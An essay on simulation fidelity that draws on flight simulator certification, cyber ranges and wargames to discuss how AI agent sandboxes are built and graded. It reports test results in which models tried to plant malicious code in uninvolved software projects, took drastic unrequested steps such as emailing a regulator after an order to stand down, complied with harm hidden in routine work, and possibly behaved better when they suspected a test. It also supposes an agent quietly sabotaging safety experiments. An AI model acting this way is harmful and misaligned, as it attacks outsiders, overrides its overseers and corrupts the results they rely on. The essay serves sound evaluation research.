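# Fidelity lessons from flight simulators, cyber ranges and military exercises for AI testing

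## What simulators, exercises and AI sandboxes are for, and what fidelity means

A simulation stands in for a real system or situation so that people or machines can act in it without the cost or danger of the real thing. Fidelity is how closely the two match, feature by feature. Flight schools, network defenders and armed forces have long relied on simulations, and each has had to decide which features are worth the expense of matching closely. Testers of AI agents (programs in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a task by itself) now face the same decision. They place agents in closed environments to find out whether the agents will misbehave. The results are useful only if an agent acts there roughly as it would in deployment, doing real work for real users.

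### Four kinds of simulation

A flight simulator reproduces an aircraft for the people who fly it. *A Handbook of Flight Simulation Fidelity Requirements for Human Factors Research* (Rehmann, Mitman and Reynolds, 1995) describes the fullest version as a full-size replica of a particular cockpit, with software that computes how the airplane behaves, a display of the outside view and a moving platform. The US Federal Aviation Administration grades these simulators in four levels. Simpler devices leave out the view or the motion, and the simplest is a desktop computer with a joystick. All of them let crews face situations that would be unsafe in the air, and let researchers control and measure what happens.

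A cyber range is an isolated computer network for training people in attack and defense or for testing tools. *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* (Braje, 2016) explains that because a range typically has no internet connection, its builders must generate all the activity on it. The paper describes software at Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts that copies websites onto local servers, substitutes an open-source mail program for Gmail, and runs virtual users that write documents, send email and can click on malicious links. Human attackers and defenders then compete amid this simulated traffic.

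Military exercises and wargames add an opponent who makes decisions. In a field exercise, real units move and communicate, while in a wargame, players control forces that exist only on a map or in a computer. In both, a staff called exercise control releases scripted events, such as the loss of a bridge. No real attack takes place, so umpires rule on what each action achieved. This is called adjudication, and because of it, a wargame's realism depends at least as much on rules and people as on equipment.

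An AI agent sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent acts through real or simulated tools without affecting outside systems. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox as requiring monitoring, a means of intervening and a record of the evidence as well as isolation, because its purpose is to support some claim about the system outside the sandbox.

### One sandbox run, step by step

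A 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, contains all the usual parts. The test, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), was meant to find out whether OpenAI's model would attack outsiders when stuck on a hard cybersecurity challenge, for instance by planting malicious code in a public software project that the challenge used. Real incidents earlier that year had raised this concern.

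A run starts from a seed instruction, which describes the scenario in ordinary language. UK AISI had a language model write 100 of these, with guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behavior. An auditor model then uses the seed to create a simulated environment for the target model, the model under test. Petri, an open-source tool introduced in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), connects the two models.

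Before it acts, the target model receives a system prompt (or developer message) with standing instructions, a user message with the task, and a list of tools, such as a command line. The task here is a challenge with certain networks as its permitted targets. Most of the UK AISI scenarios also included a compaction message, a summary that lets an agent continue a long job after its record has become too long for the model to read at once. In these scenarios, the message listed earlier failed attempts, none of which had taken place.

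The model then works in turns, reasoning in text, calling a tool and reading the result each time. In many sandboxes the result is real because the command actually runs. UK AISI explains that Inspect, its general testing software, stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it, where they run. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation, this isolated environment can include whole networks of machines. In the Astra test, no commands ran. The auditor model read each command and wrote the output that a real computer might have returned. It also played the software maintainers whom Astra tried to deceive.

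Model-written results let testers offer an agent a simulation of the whole internet with no risk of it reaching the real one, but models make some mistakes that computers do not. UK AISI's auditor got file hashes (short codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents) wrong, so the researchers gave it simple tools to help. They also let the auditor rewind the conversation and write a better answer when Astra noticed an error. Whenever Astra asked its user a question, an automatic message told it to use its best judgement and continue.

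Each run could last up to 200 turns and produced a transcript of everything the target wrote, called and read. A judge model scores such transcripts. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current standard version, in which the judge gives scores from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions and cites particular messages to justify each score. Souly and colleagues wrote more specific instructions for their judges and had people review the verdicts. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved project in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none.

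### Training, testing and demonstrating

The 29% means different things depending on what the simulation was for. People use simulations to train participants, to test participants or systems, or to demonstrate that something can happen. Realism that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

A pilot learning where to reach for a control in an unfamiliar cockpit needs that control to be in the right place and move with the right force, but the scenery hardly matters. Rehmann and colleagues therefore want training simulators to match the aircraft's equipment closely, so that habits carry over. However, *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* (Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues, 2014) reports that several empirical studies in the training of health professionals found that fidelity appeared to be independent of educational effectiveness. A crude device is acceptable if trainees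 perform well later.

A test needs realism wherever an omission would change the score. Braje gives the example of a program that detects intrusions by watching network traffic. Detection is easy on a "clean" network, which carries only the attack, but much harder among ordinary email and browsing, because the program often mistakes normal traffic for malicious. A beginner learning what one attack looks like might be better off with the clean network, but a buyer who trusted a score from it would be badly misled.

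For a demonstration, one convincing case can be enough, and its makers may look for the circumstances that produce it. Souly and colleagues did some of this alongside their measurement. They selected the 10 scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds in early testing and used the other 90 to look at the wider range. Astra attacked outsiders in 26 of 50 runs from the selected scenarios. After the researchers added a line ruling out every target not listed, it still did so in 4 of 49. This is good evidence that an explicit prohibition sometimes fails, but it doesn't show how often one would fail in deployment. Even the 29% is a rate among situations that the designers expected to be tempting.

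Some demonstrations also show very little. Early Petri auditors sometimes "browbeat" a target, in Anthropic's word, into behavior that is interesting only when unprompted. This matters most for alignment tests, which measure whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. UK AISI distinguishes these from capability tests, which measure only what the model can do.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, compared two ways of using roughly the same amount of computing. One gave the auditor 235 turns to explore many branches of a conversation, and the researchers kept the most troubling branch. The other made each step of a single 30-turn audit more realistic. The long search found worse behavior, but its transcripts were less realistic. The researchers recommend the long search for eliciting as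 much misbehavior as possible from current models, and the realistic audit when a model might be gaming the test.

### Fidelity and the terms around it

The literature has no agreed definition of fidelity. Rehmann and colleagues said so in 1995 after an extensive literature review, and cited a count of at least 22 definitions in use. A later review by Roberts and Stanton calls the concept "notorious for its lack of clear definition". Three of the many types of fidelity cover most of what an agent test needs.

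Physical fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the look, sound and feel of the real thing; for an AI agent, that means the text, files and interfaces it sees. Functional fidelity is how closely the simulation's responses to the participant's actions match those of the real system. A replica cockpit that looks perfect but has dead switches has only physical fidelity, while a desktop flight program may have only functional fidelity. A simulated puzzle can also look right but respond wrongly. In the UK AISI test, Astra correctly identified a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

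Psychological fidelity is how closely the thinking, pressures and beliefs that a simulation produces in a participant match those in the real situation. *A Literature Review of Simulation Fidelity for Autonomous-Vehicle Research and Development* argues that the concept does not apply to AI, because it describes how well a simulation engages human operators' cognitive functions. That seems right for a system that only steers a car. But language-model agents write out reasoning about whether a maintainer is a real person and whether an action is allowed, and researchers can compare that reasoning between a sandbox and real work without settling what produces it.

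Simulators, exercises and AI sandboxes all need a referent, which is the real system, data or situation against which someone judges the match. AFIT, the US Air Force's institute of technology, counts data, other models, expert predictions and known physical equations as possible referents. An airplane simulator can be compared with the airplane, but an agent sandbox often has no such definite referent, because many of the risks in question arise only in high-stakes tasks that, according to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models probably do not yet perform. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, even if the environment were realistic. Singh and colleagues add that what has to match depends on the claim the tester wants to make, so a platform has no single fidelity score.

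Two further terms describe what a simulation achieves. Transfer of training is the effect of simulator practice on later performance in the real task, which researchers measure by experiment. Transfer is negative when the practice makes real performance worse. Predictive validity is how well test results predict behavior in real operation. A desktop program might teach radio procedure very well even if a user's results in it don't predict how they will land in a crosswind.

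The last two terms to distinguish are evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and simulation awareness, its belief that the systems or people it deals with are simulated, whatever it thinks the purpose is. An agent can have one without the other. Cybersecurity challenges often have simulated parts, so an agent may correctly recognize that a server is a mock-up without suspecting that anyone is studying its behavior. *Trilemma* (2026) codes the two separately. For example, it counts an agent as simulation-aware if the agent notices that the clock advances with each tool call but never treats the people or the data as made up for it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead counts a suspicion of being in an "artificial scenario" as evaluation awareness, so the two papers' rates do not measure the same thing.

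### Two errors, and the limits of the comparison

An unrealistic agent test can find misbehavior that would not occur in deployment, or miss misbehavior that would. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) links each error to a different kind of awareness. If a model believes its victims are simulated, it may do things to them that it would not do to real people, and the test overestimates the danger. If it behaves well because it recognizes that its conduct is being tested, the test underestimates the danger. The second possibility makes one of the paper's main results hard to interpret. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and the later Opus 5.5 in none, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected an alignment test far more often, and the researchers could not determine how much of the drop came from improvement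 in the models themselves.

Both errors can also come from the script. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, the rate of troubling behavior fell for GPT-5.5 and rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier misbehavior had consisted of drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps in scenarios that combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human within reach. The more realistic audits never produced that combination, and the behavior disappeared. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests but complied when the harm was part of routine work. The cruder audits had apparently overstated one problem and missed another, although even the improved ones still differed noticeably from real use.

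A fault in the simulation can stop a model even if the model treats the simulation as real. Many of Astra's runs ended at the simulated CAPTCHA or at a failed attempt to get an email account. If those steps were harder than on the real internet, the test missed attacks.

Knowing that a model suspects a test is not enough to guess the direction of the error. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The model may suspect a test more often in scenes so obviously hazardous that it would have refused anyway. In one episode, it suspected a test, reasoned that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

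Experience with pilots is of limited help here. A trainee pilot knows the simulator isn't real, but this does little harm because the pilot can still learn better habits from it. A target model normally does not learn during a test. Its parameters stay fixed, and when the auditor rewinds a conversation, the target keeps no memory of the abandoned attempt. Testers want to predict the model's behavior, which may depend on whether the model classifies the situation as real.

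Research simulators, in which engineers watch qualified crews to predict how they will behave in flight, resemble AI sandboxes more closely. They also depend on participants believing in the simulation. Rehmann and colleagues report that pilots generally do not accept departures from normal operating practice, and that pilots who lose confidence in the simulation may stop behaving as they would in the air. Crews accept such departures if the researchers announce them at the start, but the same announcement would reveal to a target model that it was in a test.

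## How fidelity is specified, graded and approved

Aviation regulators have to decide whether a simulator is good enough to train pilots, even if people disagree about what fidelity means. Airlines have a lot of money at stake in that decision. *Pilot Sensitivity to Flight Model Dynamics in Rotorcraft Simulation* (Timson, Perfect and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate that an airline with 1,000 pilots would spend about $60 million a year on recurrent training and checks in real aircraft, and a tenth of that in simulators. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), US airlines could for many years use simulators only to supplement training in the aircraft. Since 1980, simulators have been able to replace up to 100% of the required training, testing and checking, depending on the level at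 which the FAA has qualified the device.

### The four US levels

The requirements are in Part 60 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. At every level, the controls in the replica flight deck must move in the same direction as the real ones and take the same force, but the windows don't have to open, and a fire axe can be a silhouette. The table shows some of the differences between levels, from the FAA's *14CFR60 Searchable Version*, a copy of the rule with amendments up to 2016.

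| Feature | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform motion | At least 3 directions | As A, plus effects such as runway rumble | 6 directions | As C, plus the airplane's characteristic vibrations |
| Outside view | 45° by 30° for each pilot | As A | 176° by 36° | As C |
| Longest delay beyond the airplane's own response | 300 milliseconds | As A | 100 for motion and instruments, 120 for the view | As C |
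| Behavior on and near the ground | Turns on the runway, basic crosswind control | Adds ground effect, tire forces and braking | Adds wet and icy runways, brake and tire failures | As C |
| Air and weather | Basic flight model | As A | Adds icing and windshear | Adds high-speed effects and bending of the airframe |
| Sound | Sounds of the pilot's own actions | As A | Adds rain, wipers and a crash | Adds loudness and frequency matched to recordings |
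| Credit for normal landings | None | Continuing training only | Yes | Yes |

The last row depends on the others. An airplane's lift and drag change close to the runway, a change pilots call ground effect. A Level A simulator does not have to reproduce it, so pilots get no credit for landings in one. Level B includes ground effect and the visual cues for judging how fast the airplane is sinking, but its landings count only toward crews' continuing training. Landings at Level C and above also count toward initial training.

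A device gets a single level, and one weak feature can lower it. The federal rule *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (eCFR) gives the example of a simulator that meets every Level D standard except the sound tests. The FAA could qualify it at Level C.

### An objective test, worked through

The FAA checks simulators in two ways. In an objective test, evaluators compare a recording from the simulator with data from the real airplane, normally the manufacturer's flight-test data. In a subjective test, a pilot flies the simulator and judges it.

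One objective test, power change dynamics, applies at all four levels. It covers how an airplane responds when the pilot adds power during an approach and then leaves the controls alone. The evaluators set the simulator to the same weight, configuration, speed and altitude as the airplane in the flight test. They record at least five seconds of flight, then raise the thrust to maximum continuous power or to the setting for abandoning a landing. They keep recording until 15 seconds after the power change is complete, then overlay the simulator's recording on the airplane's.

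For this test, the FAA requires the simulator's airspeed to stay within 3 knots of the airplane's, its altitude within 100 feet, and its pitch angle (how far the nose points up or down) within 1.5 degrees or 20%, whichever is looser. If the real airplane was flying at 150 knots and 2,000 feet ten seconds after the power change, the simulator would have to be between 147 and 153 knots and between 1,900 and 2,100 feet at the same moment. The test presumably leaves the airplane to respond by itself because a pilot would correct small deviations out of habit, and those corrections could hide a fault in the model.

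Tolerances are necessary because the mathematical models and the flight data are often inexact. Evaluators also use engineering judgement and fail a test when the result is clearly outside the tolerance. They require only that the simulator follow the correct trend beyond the wing's stall angle, where numbers are hard to get.

Two further provisions are useful for anyone designing a test environment. The eCFR rules out a simulator whose model is correct only at the test points, because a manufacturer who knows the list of tests could tune the software to reproduce those curves and little else. When flight data don't exist, the training simulator is compared with the manufacturer's own engineering simulation instead. The tolerance is then generally 40% of the usual one, so 3 knots would become 1.2. Both machines run the same mathematical model, so their results should differ little. Close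 agreement shows that the training simulator runs the model correctly, but not that the model is right, so the manufacturer must separately demonstrate that its simulation was developed from models validated in flight.

For practice in recovering from extreme attitudes, such as a very steep bank, the FAA also requires a display that warns the instructor during the session when the maneuver leaves the range of conditions that the model's data support. Without it, a crew could practice for some time in a part of the simulation that is mostly guesswork.

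### What pilots judge, and how a device keeps its approval

Pilots assess the simulator as a whole because separate test measurements don't establish that it flies like the airplane. Before the FAA evaluates a simulator, a pilot qualified on the aircraft type must fly every task that the rule lists for the simulator's level. The company responsible for the simulator then signs a statement that the simulator's handling, systems and cockpit represent the aircraft, and notes any exceptions. An FAA pilot makes a separate assessment.

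Approval also has to be renewed, normally every 12 months. According to the eCFR, a typical renewal takes about four hours, with a third spent on 8 to 15 objective tests and the rest on a pilot flying representative tasks. Between renewals, the company does at least four of its own inspections a year, and the FAA may visit without notice.

Changes can end an approval early. A simulator automatically loses its qualification if its owner moves it any distance to another location. If the owner changes the software in a way that affects how the simulator flies, it must notify the FAA and provide new test results. When a part breaks, the owner must list it where users can see it and normally repair it within 30 days. Until it is repaired, nobody may use the simulator for a task that needs the part. The simulator's flight computers should also stay essentially in step with updates to the airplane's,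 because an exact copy of an old version would no longer be a good match.

Crews need training on a new type of airplane before it enters service, when little flight data exists. The FAA can then grant a simulator an interim qualification based on the manufacturer's predictions, if a limited set of flight tests supports them. The interim qualification normally expires after two years, and the company has to apply again once the final data is released.

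### From one level to a grade for each feature

A single level is convenient for a regulator but gives little information about any one feature. A crew rehearsing an engine-start checklist gains nothing from a 176-degree view, and a Level D simulator may have no reliable data for an unusual emergency. Timson and colleagues warn of operators using Level D devices where they are unsuitable, "under false confidence of their capabilities". They prefer to judge fidelity by whether a simulation leads pilots to behave correctly in flight. By that standard, a desktop trainer can have high fidelity for one training requirement and almost none for another.

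Doc 9625, the simulator manual from the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), grades features such as the flight model, the view and the motion separately. A feature may be absent, generic, representative of a class of aircraft, or specific to one type. Each training task has its own required grades, so a school can look for the simplest device that meets them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a similar scheme, in which every device would have a "capability signature" listing its grade for each feature.

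The US system already does some of this. Along with a simulator's qualification level, the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification that lists the tasks the simulator is qualified for. The statement leaves out any task that nobody tested, which may include windshear training. A separate official must then approve the simulator's use in a particular training program.

Grading by feature still needs tolerances, and their basis can be weak. Timson and colleagues report that European standards for helicopter simulators took many tolerances from the airplane rules without clear justification. The standards also did not consider that a pilot flying hard might notice errors that a pilot flying gently would miss.

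To find out how much error matters, the researchers had four test pilots practice a maneuver at least four times in a baseline simulator at the University of Liverpool. They then changed the simulated helicopter's behavior by a known amount and had the pilots repeat the maneuver. The pilots knew something had changed but not what. They rated how well the baseline had prepared them, taking into account how much they had to adapt their technique. Two of them repeated some of the tests in a real Bell 412 helicopter, whose computerized controls could imitate the same changes. The ratings and the pilots' control strategy depended on the task and how aggressively the pilot flew. Four pilots are too few to set an international tolerance, but the method is good because it bases the acceptable error on changes in what the participant does, instead of borrowing a number as the older rules did.

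### Approval for a stated use

The US Department of Defense ties approval of a model or simulation to a stated purpose. Its Instruction 5000.61 distinguishes verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the software does what its design specifies. Validation assesses how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

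Suppose an official has accredited a model of an enemy radar for planning safe flight routes. A route planner mainly needs a dependable estimate of the radar's range, and may accept a slight overestimate. An engineer designing a jammer needs details of the radar's signal processing, which the model may not contain. The engineer would need a new accreditation, even though the software is the same.

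People can draw overly broad conclusions from an agent sandbox in the same way. Even if everyone accepted UK AISI's Astra scenarios as a test of attacks on outsiders, the scenarios would provide little evidence about whether the same model might sabotage its own user's code, because they include no long collaboration with that user and nobody who relies on the result.

Cyber ranges have no licensing system comparable to that for flight simulators, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts them into four classes by construction:

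- A simulation range uses software models of network equipment, usually on virtual machines. It is cheap to copy and reset, but it responds only as well as its models do.
- An overlay range runs on top of an organization's real network, servers and storage. The equipment is real, and a mistake could damage it.
- An emulation range reproduces a particular network on separate, dedicated equipment, often with realistic traffic.
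- A hybrid range combines these methods.

The same classes fit AI sandboxes quite well. The Astra scenarios, in which a model wrote the result of every command, were simulations. A sandbox that runs the agent's commands on an isolated copy of a company's servers is an emulation. Many agent tests are hybrids, with real files and a real command line but simulated colleagues. However, a class only describes how an environment is built, and a careless emulation with an empty file system may match the real system less closely than a careful simulation.

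### A fidelity statement for a coding agent

Suppose a laboratory has an agent write and run the code for its safety experiments, and worries that the agent might quietly sabotage them, for example by dropping the test cases that would show a newer model to be dangerous. The laboratory builds a sandbox to estimate how often the agent would do this during ordinary work. Aviation practice suggests that the laboratory should first write down, for each feature of the sandbox, what its real-world referent is, how to compare the two and how much difference is acceptable. One possible version follows.

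| Feature | Referent | Check | Acceptable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The prompt that the laboratory's working agents currently receive | Line-by-line comparison | Names, dates and file paths only |
| Tools | The working agents' tools, descriptions and permissions | Run the same agent software and compare the lists | None in the tools that past jobs of this kind used; the statement names any others left out |
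| Tool results | Output of the laboratory's real machines | Replay commands from past jobs, plus commands that the designers did not expect | Times, process numbers and random values; delays within the usual range |
| Work history | Records of real jobs of similar length | Trace every event in the history to a file, log or code change; compare length and error rate with real jobs | No untraceable events; length and error rate within the middle 90% of real jobs |
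| Colleagues | Messages that researchers really send to agents | Staff sort a mixture of real and simulated messages without labels | Staff pick out the simulated ones no more than 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50% |
| Consequences | The path from a code change to a decision that relies on it | Send a harmless faulty change through both the real review process and the simulated one | Same reviewers' powers, same automated tests, similar delay; the statement says where the simulation stops |

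These numbers are only illustrative, and a laboratory would do better to set them by experiment, as the Liverpool researchers did for helicopters. It could make two copies of the sandbox that differ in one feature, such as the length of the work history, and run the agent many times in each. If the rate of sabotage stays about the same, the tolerance for that feature can be loose. This is much easier with an agent than with a pilot, because the agent can start each run with no memory of the last. But if sabotage is rare, occurring in, say, one run out of 500, even a large effect would take thousands of runs to detect. The laboratory might then have to measure something more common, such as how often the agent edits files outside its task.

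It is usually best to produce tool results by running the commands for real. If an auditor model writes the results, the designers will naturally check the commands they expect, and the sandbox may be correct only for those. An agent planning sabotage might well run less common commands, such as ones that show who last edited a file or whether anyone reads a log, so the check should include these too. Testers could also borrow the idea of the instructor's warning display and mark the turn at which a run leaves the part of the environment they have checked.

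The work history needs the strictest check for internal consistency, because an agent with a real file system could search for traces of invented attempts, like those in the Astra summaries, and find none. The simplest way to avoid this is to have an agent do the earlier work in the sandbox and keep the files.

Consequences are the hardest feature to specify. A sandbox can include a reviewer and a queue of automated tests, but it can't include the dangerous model that the laboratory would later release because of a false result. There are also unlikely to be records of successful sabotage to use as a referent. An accurate entry for this row is therefore partly an exception, like those a flight simulator's owner has to note in its signed statement.

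The statement also needs an equivalent of the pilot's flight. A researcher who works with the agent every day could spend a few hours doing ordinary tasks with it in the sandbox. Someone who only reads transcripts would probably not notice faults such as a missing shortcut or a colleague who always answers within seconds. The laboratory should date the statement, name the tasks it covers and repeat the affected checks whenever the working system prompt or tools change. For a model not yet deployed, the records will come from its predecessor, so any approval should be interim and due for renewal once the new model has done some real work.

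### Attempts to grade agent environments

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents cope when something in a familiar computing environment changes. An automated system examines how an agent solved a task, finds an assumption the solution relied on, and builds a new version of the task in which that assumption is false. For example, the folder where the agent saved its results becomes read-only. The instructions and scoring stay the same.

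The researchers check separately whether each change could plausibly occur in real use and whether it was built correctly. A language model scores plausibility, and the researchers use the scores to choose a balanced set of tasks. To test the build, they require that a reference solution adapted to the change works, that the original solution fails, and that an agent succeeds at least once in the new environment without cheating. A model also reads the successful runs turn by turn to confirm that the agent encountered the change and adapted to it.

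The plausibility score is a model's judgment, which is closer to a pilot's impression than to a comparison with flight data, and it doesn't measure how often read-only folders turn up in practice. The build checks establish that the task works as intended, but not that it resembles anyone's real system. The environments still have a good deal of functional fidelity without extra effort, because they are mostly software containers in which commands really run.

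The results suggest that small mismatches between a sandbox and a real system can matter a lot. In one of the three sets of tasks, changing a single assumption cut the average success rate of seven models from 84% to 53%. The researchers kept only changes that broke the original solution, so an accidental mismatch would usually matter less. But a general list of features would make it hard to tell which mismatches are harmless. For example, a read-only folder doesn't affect an agent that writes its results somewhere else.

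*AI Sandboxes* has a broader scheme that compares families of sandboxes on fifteen dimensions, including timing, network realism and how well outsiders can reproduce a result. Singh and colleagues combine the evidence with a weakest-link rule, so strength on one dimension can't make up for weakness on another. The simulator that drops to Level C because of its sound is graded in much the same way. But which dimensions count depends on the claim. Poor network realism would limit a claim about attacks on outside computers, but need not limit one about errors in a statistics script.

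### What a grade leaves open

A grade certifies that a simulation matches the system it represents, but it doesn't establish whether the match affects the result, which may vary by feature. For example, the sound in a Level D simulator must agree with recordings from the airplane, but passing that test is no evidence that crews who train in it fly better than crews who train at Level C.

In the coding example, the sandbox could meet every tolerance in the table and still give a misleading rate of sabotage. The agent might recognize the test from something nobody thought to list, or from the task itself. Records of ordinary work can also be the wrong referent, because they consist mostly of jobs in which the agent had nothing to gain from sabotage. A sandbox that matched them perfectly would seldom create the situation that worries the laboratory. To create it, the designers have to depart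 from the records on purpose, and then they have no data for checking whether the result is realistic.

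## Which kinds of realism improved real flying

Researchers run transfer experiments to find out whether simulator training makes better pilots. One group of students trains in the simulator and then in the aircraft, while a control group trains only in the aircraft. Both groups continue until they meet the same standard, such as passing a flight check. If the simulator group needs fewer hours in the aircraft, the training has transferred.

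This design tests the simulator as a whole. To test a single feature, such as a moving cockpit, researchers train both groups in the simulator but give the feature to only one of them. This separate test is useful because a simulator might save a lot of flying time even if its most expensive feature contributes nothing.

### What an hour in the simulator saves

Simulator time also costs money, so researchers divide the flying time saved by the simulator time spent. The result is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

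(control group's aircraft hours − simulator group's aircraft hours) ÷ simulator hours

A ratio of 1 means each hour in the simulator replaces an hour in the aircraft. A negative ratio means the simulator group needed more aircraft time than the control group.

In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) used the ratio to work out how much simulator time was worth buying. They randomly assigned beginners at the University of Illinois to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the Link GAT-1, a fairly simple ground trainer, alongside lessons in a Piper Cherokee. Instructors scheduled the final flight check as soon as they expected a student to pass. The averages below cover only the students who passed.

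| Hours in the trainer | Students who passed | Average hours in the airplane | Hours saved | Transfer effectiveness ratio | Incremental ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.42 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

For the students with three trainer hours, the ratio is (45.42 − 40.26) ÷ 3, or 1.72 flying hours saved per trainer hour. For those with 11 trainer hours, it is (45.42 − 37.93) ÷ 11, or 0.68.

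The incremental ratio is the flying time saved per additional hour in the trainer, found by comparing each group with the one that had the next-lower amount of trainer time. Going from 3 to 7 trainer hours saved another 1.64 hours of flying, a ratio of 0.41 (1.64 ÷ 4). Going from 7 to 11 saved only another 0.69 hours, a ratio of 0.17, or about ten minutes of flying for each added trainer hour.

A flight school should use the incremental ratio to decide how many hours students spend in the trainer. With an instructor, the trainer cost $16 an hour and the Cherokee $22, so another hour in the trainer was worthwhile only if it saved at least 16/22, or 0.73, of an hour in the air. On the researchers' curve, the saving fell below that level between the fourth and fifth hours. The overall ratio at seven hours was still 0.97, well above break-even, even though the last four of those hours cost $64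 and saved only about $36 worth of flying.

The exact figures are uncertain. Pass rates varied a lot between the groups. This could easily be chance, but the averages would be misleading if weaker students dropped out of some groups more than others. The researchers also estimated when each student's learning curve reached a fixed level of skill. This measure gave almost the same average savings, but students varied so much that the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

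The falling return in the Illinois experiment came from adding time in one device. Realism may have diminishing returns too. Noble, in *The Relationship Between Fidelity and Learning in Aviation Training and Assessment*, discusses the education researcher Stephen Alessi's hypothesis that extra realism eventually adds little to learning and that too much can overwhelm a beginner. The Illinois experiment can't confirm this because every group used the same model of trainer.

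### The evidence on moving cockpits

Motion is a good test of whether realism helps, because it is expensive and researchers have studied it for decades. A regional airline trade group has estimated that full motion adds 25% to the cost of renting a simulator.

*Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation*, by Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, distinguishes two kinds of motion. Maneuvering motion results from the pilot's own actions, such as starting a turn, and gives feedback on them. In a stable airliner, the instruments and the outside view provide much the same information. Disturbance motion comes from outside the pilot's control, as when a gust hits or an engine fails. The theoretical case for a moving cockpit is stronger for disturbance motion, because the inner ear detects a sudden acceleration wherever the pilot is looking.

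The FAA and the Volpe Center, a US government transportation research center, therefore concentrated on disturbances. *Simulator Fidelity Considerations for Training and Evaluation of Today's Airline Pilots* (Longridge, Bürki-Cohen et al., 2001) describes their first experiment, in which experienced airline pilots trained for engine failures on takeoff. Half trained with the simulator's motion on and half with it off, then all flew with it on. The researchers chose conditions in which motion was most likely to help, with crosswinds, poor visibility and very little time to react. They found no operationally significant effect of motion on the pilots' progress or later performance. However, the simulator produced much less sideways acceleration than it should have just after the engine failed, so the motion may have been too weak to help.

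Zaal, Schroeder and Chung's *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator* reports that this experiment involved 42 crews and summarizes two later ones in better simulators. In one, 40 Boeing 747-400 pilots trained either without motion or with motion that the researchers had adjusted to suit the maneuvers. When all 40 then flew with motion, those who had trained with it held their course and airspeed less accurately during a difficult approach and reacted more slowly with the pedals in one of the engine failures. They also landed more softly, but farther along the runway. Zaal and colleagues suggest that the pilots trained without motion had learned to get more out of the instruments and the view, and could then use the motion as well once they had it.

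In the other experiment, 49 newly hired pilots trained for the Boeing 717, which they had not flown before. This time, the pilots who trained with simulator motion controlled their airspeed better afterwards, but most measures showed no difference.

These are called quasi-transfer experiments because they tested pilots in a simulator with its motion on, not in an airplane. According to Zaal and colleagues, nobody has run a true transfer experiment with a commercial airliner, which would be expensive and sometimes dangerous. The simulator is a seriously limited substitute because a motion platform can't travel far enough to sustain an acceleration as an airplane can. If motion makes no difference in such an experiment, it could still matter in flight, and if it does help, the pilots may partly have learned how the platform moves.

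Zaal and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator, which can move about ten times as far as an ordinary training simulator. They split 61 light-aircraft pilots, none of whom had flown an airliner, into four groups that trained with no motion, small-platform motion, large-platform motion, or the NASA simulator's full motion. All the pilots then flew four difficult tasks with full motion. The type of training had a statistically significant effect on 3 of the 13 objective measures: where the pilots touched down, how many extra stall warnings they set off while recovering from a stall, and how quickly they used the pedals after an engine failed. The evidence of an effect on two other measures was weaker.

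This is some of the better evidence that motion matters in realistic flying tasks, but it is not very strong. With 13 independent measures, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one significant result even if motion had no effect. Some of the differences also went in the opposite direction to the researchers' predictions. The results are clearer for simpler tasks. In an experiment on keeping a target aligned by rolling, people who trained with motion that lagged the picture by 80 or 200 milliseconds did better afterwards than those who trained with no motion or with a 300-millisecond lag.

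Results from real aircraft are less favorable. AVweb's *Simulator Training* describes a 2012 meta-analysis, *Training Effectiveness of Whole Body Flight Simulator Motion*, which combined experiments from several decades and found "no evidence that simulator motion improves flight performance in real aircraft". It did find training benefits overall, which depended on the person and the task. Motion seemed important for people with no flying experience who were learning to handle disturbances or control unstable vehicles, but not for experts practicing maneuvers in fixed-wing aircraft. Experts might still benefit from motion when they practice handling disturbances by hand, since automation now does most of their flying.

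An earlier meta-analysis, from 2005, could use only seven studies and found a small average advantage for motion, 0.16 standard deviations, that was not statistically significant.

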